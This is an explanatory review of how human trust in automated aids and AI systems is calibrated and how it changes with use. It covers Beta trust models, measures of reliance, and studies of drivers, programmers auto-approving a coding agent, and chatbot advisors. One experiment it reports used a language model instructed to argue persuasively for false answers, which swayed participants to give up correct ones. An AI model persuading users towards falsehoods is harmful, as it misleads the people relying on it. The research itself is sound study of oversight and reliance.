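# How trust in automated decision aids changes with use, and why reliable systems leave users exposed to rare errors

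## What does it mean for trust to be calibrated?

A nurse on a maternity ward watches a monitor that traces a baby's heart rate and sounds an alert when the tracing looks dangerous. The monitor is an automated decision aid, a machine that interprets information and recommends or takes an action while supervised by a person who can overrule it. Other aids include autopilots, ship navigation systems, diagnostic software and AI assistants. All of them make mistakes, so the person must repeatedly decide whether to follow the aid or check it, and learns to do this largely by watching it work.

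A long run of correct alerts gives the nurse good reason to look less hard at the next one. When a wrong alert finally comes, it is more likely to pass. This is the reliability trap: a system's good record reduces checking, so people catch its rare errors less often. An experiment with simulated heart tracings, *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, gives a small example. Participants worked with a system of low reliability, one of high reliability, or one that made a single error, and nobody in the single-error condition rejected the wrong alert. (That result alone cannot separate the effect of a good record from the plain difficulty of spotting a wrong alert.)

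"Reliability trap" is a convenient label, but researchers use other terms. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for and missing failures as a result. Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Most studies treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed them together and explained both through attention. Researchers who study AI advice more often use the terms over-reliance, for accepting a system's wrong outputs, and under-reliance, for rejecting its right ones.

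The nurse makes an omission error by missing a dangerous tracing because the monitor gave no alert, and a commission error by acting on a false alert. A silent error is a wrong output that looks complete and triggers no warning, such as a fluent chatbot paragraph that contains a false date.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance, which mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, in *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions later studies still use. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or letting the system act without a check. Lee and See connect the two with a scheme borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the system shape the user's trust,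 trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the user acts on that intention only as far as circumstances allow.

Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill affect reliance too. People also rely on systems they do not much trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts above AI for competence but went to the AI anyway, because it was always available and they could ask it without risk of looking stupid. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and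 still followed it on 61% of final trials.

People can rely on automation because they are ordered to, even if they don't trust it. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned summary of a 1997 paper, describes a railway policy that prohibited manual control in bad weather and so contributed to a collision. Under that policy, the driver had to rely on the automation whether or not they trusted it.

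*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), the paper behind that summary, gave the field its terms for misplaced reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers set an alarm to miss very little without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and users learn to ignore it. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people left to supervise it. Too much trust tends to produce misuse and too little tends to produce disuse, but not always, for the reasons above.

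### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See plot the user's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

A user can sit exactly on the diagonal and still be badly placed, because reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right, and that share depends on which cases one counts. Take an aid that is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, where an unusual case is one unlike those on which the user has seen the aid succeed. Suppose 1 case in 100 is unusual. The aid's overall reliability is then

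0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9861,

or 98.6%. Now suppose that a user expects the aid to be right 98.6% of the time, whatever the case. Over 10,000 cases the position is this:

| Kind of case | Cases | Aid's reliability | Aid's errors | User's trust | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 9,900 | 99% | 99 | 98.6% | 0.4 points too low |
| Unusual | 100 | 60% | 40 | 98.6% | 38.6 points too high |
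| All | 10,000 | 98.6% | 139 | 98.6% | none |

The user is calibrated on average because slight distrust on the 9,900 routine cases exactly cancels overtrust of about 39 points on the 100 unusual ones. But those 100 cases account for 40 of the aid's 139 errors, and they are so rare that the user has few chances to discover the problem.

This user's trust lacks resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in reliability. Lee and See describe poor resolution as a wide range of capability that corresponds to a narrow range of trust. In the example, capability ranges from 60% to 99% and trust does not change at all. A second user who expects 99% on routine cases and 60% on unusual ones is just as well calibrated on average but has much better resolution. If both users check whenever they think the aid has less than a 90% chance of being right, the first never checks anything, while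 the second checks the 100 unusual cases in 10,000, which include the 40 errors.

Lee and See's remaining property is specificity, which concerns what the trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when a user trusts one mode or component of a system more than another, as a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to manage a landing. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes from moment to moment, including when the situation changes what the system can do. The first user in the example also lacks temporal specificity, because when an unusual case reduces the aid's capability, the user's trust stays at the level set by the aid's long-run average performance.

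Forecasting research has a way to put numbers on this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability that someone states and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 splits it into parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people classifying cells, uses it to score calibration and resolution separately. The score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are overall. (Forecasters confusingly call the calibration error "reliability". Here that word always means how often the system is right.)

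Both users in the example have a calibration error of zero. The first has a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.0137, while the second has a resolution of 0.0015 and a Brier score of 0.0122. Unusual cases carry only 1% of the weight, so the scores differ little even though one user looks at every unusual case and the other looks at none. A study that reports one average score across all cases could easily miss the difference.

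### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Nobody can directly measure a user's trust as the percentage used in the arithmetic above, and each indirect measure leaves something out.

Questionnaires are the oldest way to measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of scales, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, both of which McGrath and colleagues tested on current AI applications in 2025. Scores on both changed when the experimenters made the system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But high trust is appropriate only if the system is trustworthy, so a trust score alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Trust scores also only partly predict behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, they correlated with following the AI's advice at r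 = .425, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People with higher trust also made less use of the underlying evidence (r = −.29). One participant described the reverse, saying, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

Measuring calibration requires comparing people's trust ratings with the system's actual performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 people in the UK, who each viewed 15 skin-lesion images with an AI's assessment. Participants completed a general trust questionnaire before and after, and for each case they rated their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers then compared the ratings with the AI's actual performance on those cases. Unlike a single overall rating, case-by-case ratings can in principle reveal poor resolution. However, participants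 barely distinguished between the three questions, so a "trust" rating on one case may be little more than a guess at accuracy.

Trust and accuracy are also measured on scales with different zero points, so a gap between them may come from converting one to the other. The testbed in *CRiDiT* (2026) estimated a user's trust and a system's trustworthiness as two numbers and acted on the difference. Every session began in a state of "under-trust" because of the starting values, before the user had interacted with the system.

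Behavioural measures record what people do instead of asking about their attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and then decided again. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. It counts a match whether people deferred to the AI or already had the same answer, and it doesn't distinguish between rejecting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose that two users of the aid in the table each reject 139 of its 10,000 answers, and that every question has only two possible answers. One user rejects exactly the 139 errors and makes no mistakes. The other rejects 139 correct answers and accepts all the errors, making 278 mistakes. Both have an agreement fraction of 98.6%.

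The switch fraction excludes coincidental agreement by counting only cases where the user first disagreed with the AI. It is the share of those cases in which the user then switched to the AI's advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which studied whether a chatbot could talk people out of an expert-recommended budget, used this logic because it doesn't require a correct answer. But without a correct answer, the measure cannot show over-reliance, because it counts switches towards good and bad advice equally.

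Finer measures take into account whether the person and the AI were right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. These measures come closest to what matters for the reliability trap, but they need many AI errors, and an aid like the one in the table makes only one error in about 72 cases. To observe people encountering errors, experimenters have to plant them at a higher rate, which changes the record that participants are learning from. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies apply these measures to each interaction separately and that few follow how reliance develops over time. Only 2 of the 22 experiments used people with relevant expertise.

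Researchers can also measure checking directly, by recording whether the user opens the source, looks at the raw tracing or asks the assistant to justify a claim. This measure comes closest to the behaviour that declines in the trap, but much checking goes unrecorded. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, notes that the records contain what users say next but little about what they privately believe or later decide. If someone reads an answer, looks it up in a textbook and closes the window, the log looks the same as if they had believed it at once.

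Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. The typical experiment varies how trustworthy an AI is and counts how often people follow it. Some papers have connected that count with calibrated trust and others with appropriate reliance. The objection is fair, because when people follow a better system more often, their trust may have tracked its quality, or they may have judged each piece of advice on its merits, with no settled attitude to the system. In a count of advice followed, the students who distrusted AI but used it constantly would look like people who trusted it. It is therefore safer to treat a study that measured only reliance as evidence about reliance rather than trust.

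Benk and Sokol also point out that calibration presupposes a known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was right about the distance, but distance was not all that mattered, and "which path should I take?" has no known right answer to check the tool against. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and a heart-rate alert or a skin-lesion label mostly qualifies. But people now often ask AI assistants for open-ended advice, and there may be no agreed way to fill in the table's reliability column for that.

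## Do people begin sceptical and grow more reliant?

People who ask a machine for an answer often rely on it heavily from the first question. The common account of automation, in which people start out wary and gradually stop checking as the machine works well, better fits those who give a machine a task and supervise it, such as drivers and programmers. Even some of these users never seem to go through a wary phase. The reliability trap seems to depend on the common account, because a good record can only reduce checking if people check at the start.

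### Trust before there is a track record

One way to measure initial trust is to give people advice from a source whose performance they have never seen. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them estimate again. The weight that people put on the advice is the distance they moved towards it, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

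weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. They also relied more on algorithmic advice when forecasting the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when guessing how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics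 to predict the result of the attractiveness task, and on average the academics wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

In a further experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm rather than from another participant. This is weaker evidence, because it is reasonable to expect an algorithm to do better than a single stranger.

Human-factors researchers describe a stronger expectation, the "perfect automation schema", in which people assume that machines do not make mistakes. These results show much less trust than that. Anyone who thought the algorithm infallible should have adopted its figure outright, giving it a weight of 100%, but the average weights ranged from 37% to 50%. Logg and colleagues note that people usually give advice a weight of only 30–35%, when they would often do better to give it 50%. The word "algorithm" seems to have reduced people's usual bias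 towards their own opinions.

That bias matters more when people choose between the machine and themselves. Participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the choice was between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Medicine may be another area where people start out sceptical. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and preferred doctors who did not consult one. They add that consumers generally hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, which is hard to reconcile with the dating result. The best-known work on "algorithm aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) concerns people who had just seen an algorithm make mistakes, so it is not really evidence of how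 people start out. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that work who had seen no mistakes chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement.

### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues studied how much people rely on AI advisors at first and how that changes with use. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. To establish a track record, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never over the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people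 switched to its answer.

In the first of four experiments, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback. Both ended on a question the participant was unsure about. Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last conversation much harder for the advisor by using the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The advisor was therefore always arguing for a wrong answer. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave them all feedback and compared AI advisors with human ones. The table shows how many participants switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by the advisor's record in the first four.

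| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: unsure of answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: sure, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: sure, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it. The 10-point gap in favour of the always-wrong advisor in Experiment 3 could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much more on the AI that had been right.

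Reliance was also high before the advisor had any record. In Experiment 4, participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. In Experiment 1, where participants could see the advisor's errors, switching fell over the first four conversations from 77% to 54% for the advisor that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. In Experiment 2, participants could not see the errors, and switching did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to lose trust in AI advisors rather than gain it.

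That summary slightly overstates their data. In Experiment 3, feedback cut reliance on the always-wrong advisor from 48% to 21%, but reliance on the always-right advisor was also higher with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). With roughly 50 people in each group, a 29-point difference is unlikely to be luck. Seeing the advisor proved right seems to have increased reliance where there was room for it to grow. There was almost no room in Experiments 1 and 2, where 90% of people switched to the always-right advisor's answer even without feedback.

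Experiment 4 provides weak evidence of the same pattern. The planned test compared the success rate of all the AI advisors in the first conversation (83%), including those that were right half the time, with that of the always-right AI in the last (90%), and found no significant rise. But by design, three-quarters of the first advice was true, compared with half of the last. True advice is easier to accept, so the 83% baseline was too high for a fair comparison. When the baseline was first conversations in which the advice was true only half the time, success rose from 74% to 90%, though the rise became marginal with a different baseline.

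The 67% figure is also a small example of the reliability trap. After seeing the advisor proved right four times, two-thirds of these participants gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the advisor disagreed.

The advisor's arguments seem to explain people's high initial reliance better than a belief that machines don't err, which explains little here. In Experiment 2, people whose advisor had always been right in the first four conversations rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 4.5 out of 7, though 90% of them had just followed it. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" that stated an answer. On the final question, the message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for the conversations.

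The comparison with human advisors also fits this explanation. Humans won only 50% of first disagreements. Participants did not know which kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. They could not reliably identify the humans, and humans they mistook for an AI were about as persuasive as those they correctly identified (51% against 47%). Believing that an advisor was an AI therefore probably had little effect on whether participants were persuaded. However, the AI's typical message was about four times as long as a human's.

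People without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted true advice in 81% of disagreements and false advice in only 48%. Yet by the end they were as ready to follow the advisor that had given false advice as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This matters outside the laboratory because people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know, and many answers are never clearly shown to be right or wrong.

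Several features of the experiments push the figures up. On the questions people were unsure about, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance alone. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, and an AI making the strongest case it can for a false answer is harder to resist than one that is simply mistaken. Each person also took part for only a few minutes.

A more serious problem is that most participants had presumably used chatbots before the experiment, and their trust may already have grown over months. They could therefore have trusted the AI highly at the start of the experiment even if they were sceptical when they first used one.

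### Programmers who stop approving each step

The largest body of evidence that reliance grows comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

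Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, who had around 10 sessions behind them (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops).

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users are no less careful but check at different times.

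The reading is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not show that people became more watchful. If everyone interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when auto-approving (invented rates), a group that auto-approved 20% of the time would interrupt 5% of its turns, and one that auto-approved 40% of the time would interrupt 9%. That would reproduce the whole reported rise without anyone paying closer attention in either mode. Separate interruption rates for each mode would show how closely the real figures resemble this example.

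Interruptions are also a rough measure of how often users catch errors. Anthropic found that users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how much the user trusts the agent.

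The agent asks permission by default, so a new user who approves each action individually may be cautious, or may not yet have found the option to turn this off. The 20% is therefore a poor measure of initial trust. Finding the option is a less convincing explanation for the later rise, because most people would probably find it well before their 750th session.

Another possibility, which Anthropic's article does not discuss, is that sceptical users left. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and none of them ever changes. If 50 of the 80 leave and everyone else stays, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%, even though no user has come to trust the tool more.

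This is a real concern because the most experienced users are an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Tracking the same people from their first session would show how much of the difference comes from people changing their minds and how much comes from different people making up the experienced group.

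Anthropic reports one other sign of growing reliance, in the longest stretches of uninterrupted work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. But the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth was in a small number of very ambitious uses.

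Growing trust probably explains part of the rise in auto-approval, but the records don't show how much. They do show that long-standing users let many more individual actions run without checking them first. As Anthropic acknowledges, programmers are better placed than most people to do this safely, because they can run the code and see whether it works. This makes them similar to the group in the chatbot experiments that received feedback.

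### Drivers over a month

One driving study followed the same individuals over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90 cars to drivers around Boston for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed, following distance and lane position but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed 29 drivers in three groups, separated by two software updates that Volvo made during the project.

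Trained coders marked when drivers in the video were using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands. The table shows the share of highway driving time spent on these activities, with total hours of Pilot Assist use in the last column.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
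| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to fit the common pattern of early scepticism followed by growing reliance. In the first fortnight, these drivers were less distracted with the automation on than when driving themselves, as one might expect if they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. In the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and hardly changed.

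The most dramatic change was in group A, whose drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2% later. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a press release with a later correction, reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the beginning. In the fuller analysis by Reagan and colleagues, a similar figure (17.4) compares the odds of having both hands off with the odds during manual driving in the same two weeks. The odds were 9.6 times as high as in the drivers' own first two weeks. Group B rarely took their hands off the wheel in either period.

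These percentages come from very little driving. Ten people in group A produced one hour of Pilot Assist data in total in the second fortnight, so 6.2% is less than four minutes. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes. On this combined measure, the increase in distraction was statistically significant for group B but not for group A. Group A's increase in hands-off driving was statistically significant.

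People also used the automation less as the month went on, even after adjusting for how much they drove. If the drivers who disliked it stopped switching it on, the later hours would come mainly from those who were comfortable with it. This is the same problem as sceptical programmers giving up on the coding agent, though here the researchers had at least some driving from every participant in both periods.

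Group C, which skipped the cautious phase, differed from groups A and B in several ways. Its drivers had newer software, spent far more time on the highway and received different training. The training for groups A and B stressed what the system could not do, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. Nobody can separate these causes with three small groups, and in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said that the team could not be sure the software changes were responsible. Still, the training is a plausible reason for the different starting point, because it was the drivers' first lesson in how much the system depended on them.

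### Six months of everyday AI use

There is less long-run evidence on general AI assistants. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 64% and then to 96%. Ratings of its reliability, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then fell slightly to 4.9.

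Taken at face value, the surveys show moderate trust that grew early and then levelled off while use kept rising. Between the second and third surveys, daily use rose by 32 percentage points but rated reliability did not rise. People can evidently come to rely on a tool more often without judging it more reliable, perhaps out of habit or because everyone around them uses it.

The growth also varied by type of problem. The proportion who used AI for problems they considered difficult rose from 52% to 74%, but for complex problems it stayed just under half. Willingness to consult ChatGPT about a right-angled triangle rose from 11% to 39%, while almost nobody wanted help calculating 20% of 150. By the third survey, the most common routine was to think first, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT, and then work further on the result. But the share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult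 problem had fallen from 86% to 68%.

The sample supports little more than a description. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Some people dropped out and others joined, so the averages do not follow one group of people over time. The proportion of students also rose from 43% to 61%. People who lose interest in AI may well lose interest in answering surveys about it, which would partly explain why 22 of the 23 respondents in the last survey were daily users.

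### Which users start where?

The findings conflict less if one separates accepting an answer from supervising a machine. When lay people have a factual question they can't settle themselves, the evidence suggests that they rely heavily on the machine's answers from the start, at least if they already use chatbots. Their reliance falls when they see errors and can rise further when they see the machine succeed, but without feedback it stays about the same.

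People who let a machine act on its own are more likely to begin sceptical and grow more reliant, supervising it closely at first and less closely within weeks. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because the driving data cover only a few hours and the group of programmers keeps changing. The initial caution also seems to depend on more than the user's own disposition. The drivers who watched closely had just been trained on the system's limits, and the programmers who approved every step were using a product that prompted them to do so by default. Different training or a different default might have removed much of the apparent scepticism on the first day.

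Professional forecasters and people facing medical decisions are the most likely to start out doubting a machine's judgement. None of the longer studies followed either group, so they don't show whether that scepticism fades with use.

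## How does each success or failure change trust?

Treating trust as a running estimate is one way to explain how a wary user comes to rely on a machine. The user starts with an expectation and adjusts it a little after each success or failure. This explanation fits some people well, but a large minority respond to successes and failures in other ways, and many people's stated expectations hardly change.

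### A tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put the idea into a simple model. A user's trust depends on two numbers, a and b, which represent the evidence for and against the system:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

When the system succeeds, the user adds a fixed weight to a. When it fails, the user adds a different weight, usually a larger one, to b. The starting values represent what the user expected before seeing the system work. (The model takes its name, the Beta model, from the beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose average is a ÷ (a + b).)

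Suppose a sceptic starts with a = 1 and b = 3, and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 5.

| What the user has seen | a | b | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 successes | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 successes, then a failure | 3 | 8 | 0.27 |
| 60 successes | 61 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 60 successes, then a failure | 61 | 8 | 0.88 |

The same failure lowers trust by 23 points after two successes but by only 7 after sixty. A failure removes a share of the user's current trust equal to the failure's weight divided by the new total of a and b. That share is 5/11 (nearly half) after two successes and 5/69 (about 7%) after sixty. Each success also raises trust by less than the one before. The first raises the sceptic's trust by 15 points and the sixtieth by less than a tenth of a point.

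A long record of success therefore makes a user less likely to resume checking after an error. For example, a user might check whenever they think the aid has less than a 90% chance of being right. After 60 successes, one failure lowers their trust to 88%, so they begin to check. After 200 successes, the same failure lowers it only to 96%, so they don't. Not checking is sensible if the aid hasn't changed, since one error in 201 cases is weak evidence against it. It is less sensible if the aid has just got worse, or if the error came from an unusual kind of case, because the model counts old and new cases of every kind together.

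After enough cases, trust settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability r, the weight of a success s and the weight of a failure f:

settled trust = (r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If the weights are equal, trust settles at r, so the user is calibrated on average. With the sceptic's weights, trust settles lower, at 95% for an aid that is right 99% of the time and 64% for one that is right 90% of the time. For the aid in the first section, which was right on 98.6% of all cases but only 60% of unusual ones, it settles at about 93%. This user underestimates the aid overall but overestimates it by 33 points on unusual cases.

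Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people from an earlier experiment. Each person ran 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones, whose threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust after every trial. Most gave failures more weight than successes. The model received each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its predictions were typically off by 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. When it received only every 25th rating, its typical error rose to 8.5 points.

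The model also assumes that users learn immediately whether the system was right. Without that feedback, they can't count its successes and failures. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that an advisor's record made no detectable difference to people who never learned the answers.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much trust in an automated aid changes after a single trial. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then in each of 40 trials chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

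| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust roughly three times as far as successes. People can show this pattern whether or not they weigh the evidence fairly, so it doesn't establish that they hold failures against a machine more than they should, although researchers often interpret it that way. If someone's trust in an 80% reliable aid has settled, the eight rises in ten typical answers have to cancel out the two falls, so each fall must be four times as large as each rise.

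Final trust levels are a better test. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then, and if a rating of 74 means an expected accuracy of 74% (a doubtful conversion), Guo and Yang's formula implies that a failure counted 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. People seem to give failures extra weight, but much less than the sceptic in the example does.

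People also judged the aid partly by how its advice turned out for them. Trust fell by 5.0 points when they followed wrong advice and gave up a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong both times. Some of the gap may instead arise because people are probably more likely to follow wrong advice when their trust is high, and in the Beta model a failure lowers trust more when trust is higher. For right advice, the final outcome made no significant difference.

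The researchers also found a contrast effect. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's own first answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right. The corresponding difference for wrong advice (5.0 points against 4.2) was only marginally significant. The contrast effect may not be a bias, because Lee and See define trust as an expectation of being helped, and an aid helps more when it is right on questions the user gets wrong than on questions the user also gets right.

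All of these changes depended on participants being told how they had done. Outside the laboratory, an error that the user spots and overrides probably reduces trust somewhat, but an error that nobody discovers does not, and the user may even count it as a success.

### Disbelievers and oscillators

Some of Guo and Yang's participants did not behave as the model predicted. Four almost always reported very low trust, and others swung up and down with no clear relation to the drones' performance. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for the same types among 130 people. Each person worked for 100 trials with a threat detector that was only 62–70% reliable. Chung and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how badly the Beta model predicted it. The starting trust below comes from each group's average values of a and b.

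| Type | People | Starting trust | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Typical prediction error | Trials followed without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bayesian decision maker" | 91 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 6 points | 42% |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 6 points | 18% |
| Oscillator | 14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 24 points | 40% |

Three people in ten were therefore disbelievers or oscillators. For the average disbeliever, a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success, so no realistic record would have led them to trust the aid. The model can describe disbelievers only with weights that make good performance almost irrelevant, and it can't describe oscillators even with such weights.

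The other 91 may also not deserve the label "Bayesian decision maker" (after Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence). Their starting values averaged 232 for a and 128 for b, so adding about 2 to either hardly changes their trust. With those averages, a single failure lowers trust by a third of a point out of 100, and a whole session of 66 successes and 34 failures moves it from 0.64 to 0.66. These averages may not describe any one person, but someone who set the slider to 65 and left it there would have landed in this group, because their trust was fairly high and easy to predict. The group also gave failures slightly less weight than successes, which is another reason to doubt that everyone overweights failures.

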